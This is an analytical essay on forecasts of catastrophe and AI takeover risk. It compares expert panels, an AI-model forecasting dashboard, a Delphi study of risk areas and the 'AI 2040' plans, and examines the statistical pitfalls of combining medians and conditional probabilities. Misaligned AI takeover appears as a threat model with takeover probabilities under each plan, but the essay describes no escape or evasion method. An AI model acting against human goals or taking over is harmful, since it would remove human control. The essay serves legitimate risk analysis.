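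The concerned and sceptical groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected many important tasks to need people for a long time, and thought machines would be slow to master physical work. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. So part of the dispute is about timing, and asking about a later deadline reduces it.

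The rest of the disagreement is about whether powerful AI would want to kill everyone, whether it could, and whether people would stop it. A concerned participant called Teshi observed that sceptics treated success as the default, while the concerned group, like Soares in his dispute with Carlsmith, treated failure as the default and asked what would have to go right. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary, and no choice of deadline or definition settles that. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which had lasted hundreds of thousands of years would soon die out, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves.

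The forecasters' record so far hasn't settled the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts from the 2022 tournament with the answers to the first 38 questions to come due. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about the long term than the less accurate ones. Many more questions come due in 2030, and the institute has since started collecting forecasts from a newer panel of experts.

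### Fifty-nine safety leaders in 2026

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%.

The median matches the concerned group's 25% at the start of the 2023 project, but it covers a broader event, because the question included permanent disempowerment and didn't require AI to be the cause. Respondents also interpreted the question in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. A third expected most of the risk to come from the wider effects of new technology, such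 as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed.

Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher answers, but the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.25, so expected timing explains about 6% of the variation.

The larger problem with any comparison is who answered the survey. Most people who attend a conference on existential risk already think the risk deserves their attention, and the lowest answer, 5%, was more than twice the highest final forecast among the 2023 sceptics. The survey can show how worried this community was, but not how worried experts in general were or whether the two sides had moved closer since 2023. If 59 people with the sceptics' views had also answered, the median would have fallen from 25% to below 5% without anyone changing their mind.

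## Expert and AI forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) draws on a wider group than a conference of safety leaders. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. It also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the results of the panel's ninth survey, or "wave", which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

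As in the institute's 2022 tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause one by 2030, 2050 and 2100. It collected estimates that assumed nothing about AI progress, and others that assumed progress up to 2030 would be slow or rapid. These are the experts' medians:

| Assumption about progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
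|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In LEAP's longer descriptions from 2025, rapid progress meant AI that could write prize-worthy novels, finish years of research in days or weeks, and develop new cures for cancer by itself. Slow progress still included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help. LEAP had no scenario in which AI stops improving.

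Both scenarios describe the world only in 2030, so a forecaster who assumes slow progress until then can still expect superhuman AI in 2040. The estimate of 2% by 2100 is therefore for a world where powerful AI arrives later, if at all, and shouldn't be read as the risk from AI that remains an assistant.

The institute describes the risk under rapid progress as roughly five times the risk under slow progress, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is 12.5. A likely reason is that under slow progress no very powerful AI exists before 2030, but there is plenty of time to develop some by 2050. The difference in risk grows from 0.9 percentage points by 2030 to 8 by 2100.

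Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts presumably allowed for such restrictions when they estimated the risk, so their figures do not assume business as usual.

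### From cumulative figures to yearly rates

The experts' median rises from 0.3% by 2030 to 5% by 2100. Most of the increase comes from counting more years rather than from a higher risk per year. The 2100 figure is about 17 times the 2030 figure, and it covers a period about 16 times as long, measured from the survey to the end of each year.

Hazard rates make this clear. If P₁ is the probability of catastrophe by an earlier date, P₂ the probability by a later one, and n the number of years between them, the average hazard rate h over those years is:

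h = 1 − ((1 − P₂) / (1 − P₁))^(1/n)

For 2030 to 2050, the experts' chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 99.7% to 98%. Someone who reaches the end of 2030 without a catastrophe therefore has a 98.3% chance (98/99.7) of avoiding one for another twenty years. That leaves a risk of 1.7%, or about 0.09% a year. The same calculation for the other periods and scenarios gives these rates:

| Average yearly risk | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
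|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| No assumption | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Rapid progress to 2030 | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The experts' unconditional forecasts imply a nearly constant yearly risk. Extending their rate for the years up to 2030 gives about 4.8% by 2100, close to the 5% they forecast. Their forecasts assuming slow progress imply a yearly risk that more than doubles after 2030, which is consistent with powerful AI arriving late.

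The fall in yearly risk after 2050 is harder to interpret. The experts may expect people to get better at managing AI. But a forecaster's estimate of the yearly risk can also fall when nothing becomes safer, because each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the danger was always small. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI carries a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, and a 90% chance that it carries none. She would put the risk for the coming year at 0.1%. After fifty years without a catastrophe, she would give the dangerous case only about a 6% chance and put the yearly risk at 0.06%. Rounding might also explain the fall. If the median forecast for 2100 had been 6% instead of 5%, the yearly risk after 2050 would have been 0.08%, almost the same as before.

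LEAP also asked experts about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts gave a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. Assuming the condition means an event by 2050, the unconditional chance of one by 2035 is about 31% (62% × 50%). Reporting the 50% figure without its condition would therefore overstate the risk.

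The hazard rate is about 3.9% a year in both the first nine and a half years and the next fifteen, so the experts do not seem to expect the danger to decline. Each period holds half of the probability, although the second is longer, because only the first disaster counts and it may already have happened by the later years.

### Recovering the unconditional forecast from the scenarios

One person's unconditional risk is a weighted average of their risks in the different scenarios, so it is tempting to work backwards from the panel's medians to find how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. If slow and rapid were the only possibilities, and w were the probability of rapid progress, the figures for 2050 would give:

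2% = w × 5% + (1 − w) × 1%, so w = 25%

The same method gives 24% with the figures for 2030 and 37.5% with those for 2100. These should all be the same number, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and a consistent person's probability of rapid progress by then doesn't depend on the deadline for the catastrophe.

One problem is that LEAP's 2025 scenarios included a third, moderate one, and the published medians for catastrophe cover only slow and rapid progress. Any weight that belongs to moderate progress has to go to one of the other two. Even a complete set of scenarios would not solve the problem, though, because medians don't combine the way one person's probabilities do. In this invented example, three forecasters consider only two scenarios, and each is perfectly consistent:

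| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 10% | 20% | 2% | 3.8% |
| David | 50% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Elif | 80% | 5% | 1% | 4.2% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 2% | 4.2% |

Combining the first three medians gives 6%, but the median overall risk is 4.2%. Someone working backwards from 4.2% would infer that the typical forecaster gave rapid progress a 27.5% chance, but the median was 50%. The medians don't combine consistently because they come from different people. David's forecast is the median for risk under rapid progress, while Elif's is the median for overall risk, and she thinks rapid progress is more likely and less dangerous than he does.

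This effect could be large in real panels. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

If each forecaster's overall risk lies between their own slow and rapid figures, the median overall risk must also lie between the slow and rapid medians. It does for all three dates in the LEAP figures, so they provide no evidence that the experts were inconsistent.

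To combine the scenarios properly, the institute would have to multiply and add each respondent's own numbers before taking the median. It used a similar method to estimate AI's share of the total risk. It divided each respondent's risk of an AI catastrophe by their risk of a catastrophe from any cause, so each ratio reflects one person's actual view. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

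### A share of panellists reported as a probability

LEAP's 2025 results seemed to supply the missing scenario weights. The white paper by Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and 28% to slow progress, leaving 49% for moderate progress. With these weights, the unconditional medians for catastrophe imply a risk under moderate progress of 0.10% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 4.4% by 2100. These results look plausible because they all lie between the slow and rapid figures.

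But the experts were predicting what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress that had occurred. They were not giving the probability of each scenario. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid". Readers pointed out the difference in November 2025, and the institute corrected the wording of the white paper.

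A predicted share of votes can't be treated as a probability, because experts with very different beliefs about AI can predict nearly the same share. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, would answer 23%. Another expert might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it otherwise. He would predict an average share of 24% (16% + 8%).

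Some respondents misread the question as asking for a probability, so even the corrected description may not reflect what everyone meant. Under the "best match" wording, a world that falls well short of the rapid scenario still counts as rapid if the moderate scenario fits it even less well.

The institute asked about the panel's vote because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while a vote gives a definite result for scoring the forecasts. It could have kept that advantage by asking two questions, one about which scenario will come true and one about how the panel will vote.

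In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panelists answered a more direct question about when the rapid scenario would arrive, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Dates are more informative about the missing weight than votes are, but a median date doesn't determine it. Two people who both give 2045 as their median might put the chance of the scenario arriving by 2030 at 2% and 20%.

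### Four AI models and one median

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts from AI models in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*. AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts.

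The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the results from 10 September. This table compares them with the medians of the LEAP experts and of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI: AIRO | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
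| Caused by AI: LEAP experts, 2026 | – | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Caused by AI: AI experts, 2022 | – | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| From any cause: AIRO | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| From any cause: LEAP experts, 2026 | – | – | 4.2% | 10% |

AIRO's forecasts for an AI catastrophe are close to those of the 2022 experts and, for 2050 and 2100, more than twice those of the LEAP experts. For 2030, though, AIRO's forecast implies a higher yearly risk. The 2022 experts' 0.35% covers more than eight years, or about 0.04% a year, while AIRO's later forecast of 0.47% covers four years and four months, or about 0.11% a year.

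AIRO's yearly risk also varies much more over time than LEAP's. It is about 0.01% for the first year, averages 0.14% for the rest of the period to 2030, rises to 0.29% between 2031 and 2050, and falls back to 0.14% after 2050. If the first year's rate continued until 2100, the total would be only about 0.7%, so the length of the period explains little of the increase in AIRO's cumulative risk. The models' forecasts imply that the danger grows sharply over the next few years and peaks before 2050, but the dashboard has too few dates to show when.

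For 2050 and 2100, AIRO's unconditional figures are higher than the LEAP experts' figures under rapid progress, which were 5% and 10%. Different expectations about the speed of progress are therefore not enough to explain the gap. A forecaster who accepted the experts' conditional figures could not reach AIRO's 6% for 2050 even if certain that progress would be rapid, as long as moderate progress carried a lower risk. The typical model must assign a higher risk than the typical expert does in at least one scenario.

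### How much four models add to one

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. Because the median is the average of the middle two forecasts and neither can exceed 7.5%, both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the models therefore gave between 4.5% and 7.5%, and Opus 5 was far below them.

The median of four models' forecasts can change a lot when one model is replaced. Suppose the middle two models both gave 6%, and a new model with the same forecast as Opus 5 replaced one of them. The median would drop from 6% to 3.75%, even if neither the risk nor any model's forecast had changed. AIRO always uses the highest-scoring models, so it replaces models by design. Comparing the figure from week to week therefore requires checking whether the same models produced it.

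The three similar answers are also weaker evidence than they would be from people who had worked separately. All four models come from two companies, and they can read the same websites, including published expert forecasts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models AI Impacts' survey question about future AI advances and found that their answers tended to agree closely. The average answer was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of answers from the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%.

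The 241 models probably learned from much of the same writing, in which 10% is a familiar number. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, but their estimates were no higher or lower. More expensive models gave higher estimates. If that also holds for AIRO's questions, using only the most capable models may raise its headline figure.

The 10.2% and AIRO's 12.3% are probabilities of different events. The survey question has no deadline and includes disempowerment that people survive, while AIRO's figure covers only outcomes with mass death by 2100. AIRO has a separate question about disempowerment.

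### AIRO's forecasts under faster progress

AIRO also asks each model to forecast the highest score that any AI will have reached on the capabilities index six months later. In September, the median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then estimated the risk again, assuming a score that it thought had only a 25% chance of being exceeded. Under that assumption, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

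LEAP's figure for 2030 more than triples under rapid progress, from 0.3% to 1%. AIRO's condition is a moderately high score after six months, whereas LEAP's is the fastest of its scenarios after four and a half years. Because these conditions differ, the increase doesn't show that the experts' forecasts depend more on AI's abilities than the models' forecasts do.

The condition differs across the four models because each model's is based on its own forecast of the score. A high score might be 178 for one model and 184 for another. The factor of 1.42 is the effect of a surprise of a certain size relative to each model's forecast, so it can't be used as the effect of reaching any particular score.

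The law of total probability also constrains the models' forecasts for slower progress. The conditional risks, weighted by the probability of each score, must average to the unconditional risk. In a simplified case where every score in the upper half of the distribution multiplies the risk by 1.42, scores in the lower half must multiply it by 0.58 on average. A model's estimates would therefore be inconsistent if they rose after high scores but stayed the same after low ones.

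### Whether AI forecasters can handle an "if"

The institute bases its case for trusting AIRO mainly on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy, on which an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes AI forecasters as equal to or better than the best humans on traditional questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, is more sceptical of such comparisons. In one analysis, an AI beat a human crowd only after researchers applied a statistical correction to its forecasts but not to the crowd's. Even if AI models do match the best humans on questions that have already been settled, that would not show how well they forecast an unprecedented disaster, decades ahead, under an assumption that may turn out false.

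Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models in about late 2025, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought the models were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and would not guess whether the models were better than an average intelligent person. The institute is working on a new test.

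*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests the narrower question of whether models' probabilities obey the law of total probability. In one type of problem, a model is given reports on a claim from several sources, along with each source's past record. In separate conversations, Potash asks for the probability that the claim is true, the probability that a given source is careful, and the probability that the claim is true in each of two cases, if the source is careful and if it is careless. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the source is careful, a 90% chance that the claim is true if the source is careful, and a 40% chance if it is careless. Its overall probability for the claim should then be 75% (63% + 12%). If it gives 82% when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent by seven percentage points.

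The two most consistent of the seven models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave answers that were inconsistent by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Answers from Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were inconsistent by larger amounts, and the inconsistencies remained when Potash reworded the questions. This matters for a system like AIRO because repeating a question and averaging the answers removes random variation but not persistent inconsistencies.

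An error of two percentage points is minor when the answer is 75%, but it would be four times AIRO's estimate for 2030. Potash also measured the errors as changes in the logarithm of the odds, which suits small probabilities better. On this scale, the average error for Opus 5.5 was 0.12, which would turn 0.47% into 0.53%. Haiku's persistent inconsistency was 0.35, which would multiply small odds by 1.42, the same factor that AIRO reports for faster progress. AIRO uses much stronger models than Haiku, so the factor it reports is probably not just noise of this kind. However, Potash chose problems with true answers between 10% and 90%, and the same consistency may not extend to probabilities below 1%.

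Consistency is also easier to achieve than accuracy. A model that puts the risk at 1% whatever happens to AI progress obeys the law of total probability, even if 1% is wrong. But inconsistency is a useful warning, because in all seven models Potash found larger errors where the answers were less consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes similar checks for forecasts. One multiplies the probability of A by the probability of B given A and compares the result with the model's direct estimate of the probability of both, allowing for random variation. The institute could check AIRO in the same way by asking for the risk at several possible scores and comparing the weighted average with the headline figure.

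None of these checks would detect a forecaster who misjudges how fast AI is improving. Alexander notes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, by the end of the year, but AI did solve one in that time. In 2025 the median LEAP expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040.

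This kind of error affects the unconditional forecast even if the conditional ones are sound. The LEAP experts answered in May and June 2026, before the year's most striking results, so their conditional forecasts may have held up better than their unconditional forecast of 5%.

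## Risk estimates with and without countermeasures

The LEAP experts had to decide for themselves how much people would do to reduce the risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) stated that assumption in the question, asking experts to rate the same dangers twice, once assuming no new precautions and once assuming some. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's answers and reasons. The 272 participants, specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, answered between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds.

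The study covered 24 areas of risk, from scams and loss of privacy to AI systems that act against human goals. Participants rated only the areas they knew about, so each result comes from between 34 and 163 people. For each area, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. They did this under two assumptions:

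- Business as usual: organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no precautions specific to AI.
- Pragmatic mitigations: organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

The business-as-usual assumption is close to the one behind Ord's figure of 1 in 3. This table shows the average share of points that participants gave to the catastrophic level in eight of the areas:

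| Area of risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI that acts against human goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Environmental harm | Over 10% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Over 10% | 11% |

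"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could lead to mass harm, whether through misuse, misaligned AI or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 areas had risk estimates above 10%. With pragmatic mitigations, only five did: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. No area fell below 5%.

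Saeri and colleagues treat 10% as a convenient reference point, not a natural boundary. The 95% confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so another panel might well have put that area below 10%. They also deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because they feared that a concrete figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor the experts' answers. The experts may therefore have had different measures in mind, from a few extra safety tests to an international inspectorate.

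The study has no unconditional estimates, because nobody gave a probability for either scenario. A reader who thought the two scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities would put the risk from dangerous capabilities at about 17%. But governments might go far beyond cost-effective measures, or companies might drop precautions they take now, so the unconditional risk could be below 12% or above 21.5%.

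### From a hurricane's worth of damage to extinction

The catastrophic level began at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. It had no upper limit, so it also included threats to humanity's existence. Carlsmith equated a trillion dollars with about six Hurricane Katrinas, and by that measure a single Katrina would qualify. An expert who gave this level 20 points might have been thinking of a ruinous cyberattack, a world dictatorship or the end of humanity. The answer shows only an upper limit on the expert's probability of extinction, which is 20% for that area and period.

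Reading these figures as probabilities of extinction would be misleading, as the results for environmental harm show. With pragmatic mitigations, the experts put environmental harm at 12% and AI that acts against human goals at 9%. If both were probabilities of extinction, the experts would consider the energy use and carbon emissions of data centres more likely than rogue AI to wipe out humanity by 2030. More probably, many of them thought environmental damage could easily reach $100 billion.

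The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is about sixty times the 0.35% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. But the tournament defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's threshold was one million deaths or a $100 billion financial loss. LEAP's question about a smaller disaster is a closer match because it also used a $100 billion threshold. Its experts' answers imply a risk of 3.9% a year, or about 18% over five years. That is similar to the highest Delphi figures, although LEAP counted disasters from any use of AI and required only 50 deaths.

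Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after testing the questionnaire on six people, because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. They left the ceiling of the level below at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

The participants also differed over what to compare the harm with. One asked whether "harm" meant all harm involving AI, or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. This expert gave the example of formulas that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some formulas overestimate it for certain groups, whose members then receive fewer transplants, and some of these patients die waiting. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance wouldn't cover, the same patients might have died anyway. For AI, the choice of comparison matters most in areas such as fraud and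 cyberattacks, where losses were already large.

### Why eighteen risks above 10% don't make 180%

The probabilities for the 18 areas add up to more than 180%. This total is the average number of areas in which a catastrophe would occur, so it can exceed 100%, unlike a probability. We can infer little from it about the chance of at least one catastrophe.

A single event can count in several areas. If competition led a company to release a system that helped terrorists make a biological weapon, the resulting deaths could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the last two areas overlap and that AI help in making such a weapon plausibly belongs in both.

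For someone who held all of the panel's average views, the chance of at least one catastrophe would depend on how much the areas overlap. If every catastrophe in the other areas were also a catastrophe of dangerous capabilities, the chance would be 21.5%. If 18 areas each carried an independent 10% risk, it would be 85%, since the chance of escaping all of them would be 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. If catastrophes in different areas tended to exclude one another, the chance of at least one could approach 100%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for this joint probability, and they warn against inferring that the experts thought it was high.

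### The odds in "AI 2040"

*AI 2040* describes a much more ambitious set of countermeasures. It was published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, and its six authors include two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. They let each other inspect their data centres and delay superintelligence until 2040.

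The paper calls this course Plan A and describes it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It predicts what the plan would do if adopted, but not that it will be adopted. Without a deal, AI research in the scenario would have become fully automated in 2030, so the 2040 forecast for superintelligence is conditional on a deal.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) compares Plan A with several other ways the United States might respond. Lifland estimated how each would turn out if someone attempted it from early 2029, and five of the authors estimated how likely each was to happen. The takeover risks below are 100% minus Lifland's estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI.

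| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Takeover risk | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the US and China slow down, and each checks on the other | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3% to 15% |
| B: the US sabotages China's AI programme and spends its lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8% to 15% |
| C+: the US regulates its own companies and restricts exports | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8% to 25% |
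| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety, without regulation | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10% to 20% |
| D: companies race, with at least 1% of resources going to safety | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25% to 50% |

The plans need very different amounts of political will. Plan A requires two rival governments to accept each other's inspectors, while Plan D, which the authors consider most likely, requires no new decision from either. Plan D still includes some safety work, so its 75% risk estimate does not apply to a scenario with no safety work at all. Plan S would halt the most advanced AI development indefinitely. Lifland gave no figures for it, and the authors include its probability under "other".

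Lifland wrote that he was "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he was confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His estimates also imply a 30% chance under Plan A of avoiding a takeover but still missing a great future, assuming that no great future includes a takeover. The authors think this could happen if, for example, a handful of people controlled the only superintelligent systems.

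In a late July interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo gave a lower figure for what sounds like the same case, roughly a 15% chance of "total catastrophe" even given Plan A (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). He may be more optimistic about the plan than Lifland is, but the two conditions may also differ. Lifland's 28% applies if someone attempts Plan A, and an attempt can fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that one attempt in five collapses into a race with a 75% risk. Those failures would account for 15 of the 28 percentage points, and the risk when the plan holds would be about 16% (13/0.8), close to Kokotajlo's figure.

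### One overall risk from several plans

The law of total probability combines the risks under each plan into a single figure. The odds of each plan are ranges, so the next table uses their midpoints. The midpoints for the five plans add up to 89.5%, leaving 10.5% for other courses, including Plan S. The calculation assumes that those other courses are as dangerous as the average of the five plans.

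| Plan | Odds | Takeover risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 28% | 2.5% |
| B | 11.5% | 50% | 5.8% |
| C+ | 16.5% | 55% | 9.1% |
| C | 15% | 60% | 9.0% |
| D | 37.5% | 75% | 28.1% |
| Other | 10.5% | 61% (assumed) | 6.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 61% |

This 61% combines one person's risk estimates with the middle of five people's odds for the plans, and no author has endorsed it. Changing the odds doesn't change the total much. If Plan D gets 25% and every other named plan gets the top of its range, the odds add up to 100% and the total is 56%. If Plan D gets 50% and the others get the bottom of their ranges, the total is about 66%. The totals are close because only Plan A has a risk below 50%, and nobody put the odds of Plan A above 15%.

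The calculation also leaves out any takeover before 2029, when the plans begin. That omission would matter for Kokotajlo, whose median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. In addition, Lifland's figures are medians across different ways of carrying out each plan. As with Bates's simulated results, a median can be far from the average that an overall probability requires.

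Making Plan A 10 percentage points likelier would lower the total by 4.7 points, to about 56%, if those points came from Plan D, but by only 2.7 points if they came from Plan C+. A smaller improvement in the plan can also lower the total more if it is easier to achieve. For example, moving 30 points from Plan D to Plan C+ would lower the total by 6 points, more than moving 10 points from Plan D to Plan A.

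The plans may not be mutually exclusive either. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, which would begin as Plan C+ and might end as Plan A. Forecasters have to decide in advance which plan such a future falls under, or they could count it twice.

The odds are still changing. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of "Plan A (or something like it)" at 5% to 20%, compared with the 3% to 15% in Hamamoto's account. The looser wording could explain the difference, which has little effect on the total, since raising Plan A from 9% to 12.5% at the expense of Plan D lowers the 61% by less than two points. On a podcast from Lawfare, a law and national security publication, Kokotajlo explained why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. The authors published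 the plan in the hope of making its adoption more likely, so this is another forecast that may affect its own outcome.

### Conditioning and intervening

Lifland estimates the risk of AI takeover at 75% under Plan D and 28% under Plan A. Replacing the race with Plan A would not necessarily reduce the risk by 47 percentage points, because the circumstances that lead to Plan A may themselves make takeover less likely. Similarly, people who own running shoes probably have healthier hearts than people who don't, but this is partly because people who already look after themselves buy running shoes, so giving everyone a pair would not make them all equally healthy.

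The conditional probability P(C | A) reflects whatever else is true in the futures where A happens. Someone deciding whether to bring about A needs the probability of C if they make A happen and change nothing else except through A. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as P(C | do(A)). The two probabilities differ when something that makes A more likely also affects C other than through A.

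Governments able to agree on Plan A would probably be unusual in other ways. They might have more competent officials, less hostile relations or a public that takes the danger seriously, and any of these could lower the risk even without the plan. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the story makes America "wise and foresightful by narrative fiat", while other countries behave as they normally would. An estimate of the risk in that story includes the benefits of both a wise government and the plan.

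This invented example has 1,000 equally likely futures, and in each one governments either adopt the plan or race. The last column matches Lifland's figures for Plans A and D.

| | Careful governments | Careless governments | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures with the plan | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Takeover risk in those futures | 20% | 60% | 28% |
| Futures with a race | 150 | 750 | 900 |
| Takeover risk in those futures | 50% | 80% | 75% |

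The plan lowers the risk by 30 points for careful governments and by 20 for careless ones. If the governments in all 900 racing futures adopted the plan without becoming more careful, the risk in those futures would fall from 75% to about 53%. That 22-point drop is less than half of the apparent 47-point difference. The rest of the difference arises because 80% of the governments that adopt the plan are careful, compared with 17% of those that race.

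The error can also make the plan look less effective than it is. Governments might agree to Plan A only after an accident had shown that AI was far harder to control than most people thought. If the risk in those futures would have been 90% in a race, a 28% risk under the plan would mean that the plan had reduced the risk by 62 percentage points.

Lifland's estimates "assuming each plan" could be either of these kinds of probability. If he imagined the futures in which each plan is likely to come about, his figures are conditional probabilities, which are the right ones for calculating the overall risk, but the 47-point gap may overstate or understate what Plan A would achieve. If he imagined the same world following different plans, the gap is his estimate of the plan's effect, but the overall figure of 61% is calculated from slightly wrong inputs.

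Reading the conditional probabilities as effects is the more serious of the two mistakes. In the invented example, it more than doubles the apparent benefit of the plan. The other mistake is to calculate the overall risk from the risks that would result from imposing the plan or the race on all 1,000 futures (50.8% and 73.1%). This gives 70.9%, close to the true overall risk of 70.3%.

In practice, anything that changes a government's decision will change other things too. A campaign that persuades a president to adopt Plan A might also make officials more careful, and so achieve more than the plan alone would. A reluctant government might instead adopt a distorted version of a plan. The paper warns, for example, that Plan B could easily turn into sabotage without the slowdown that is supposed to follow.

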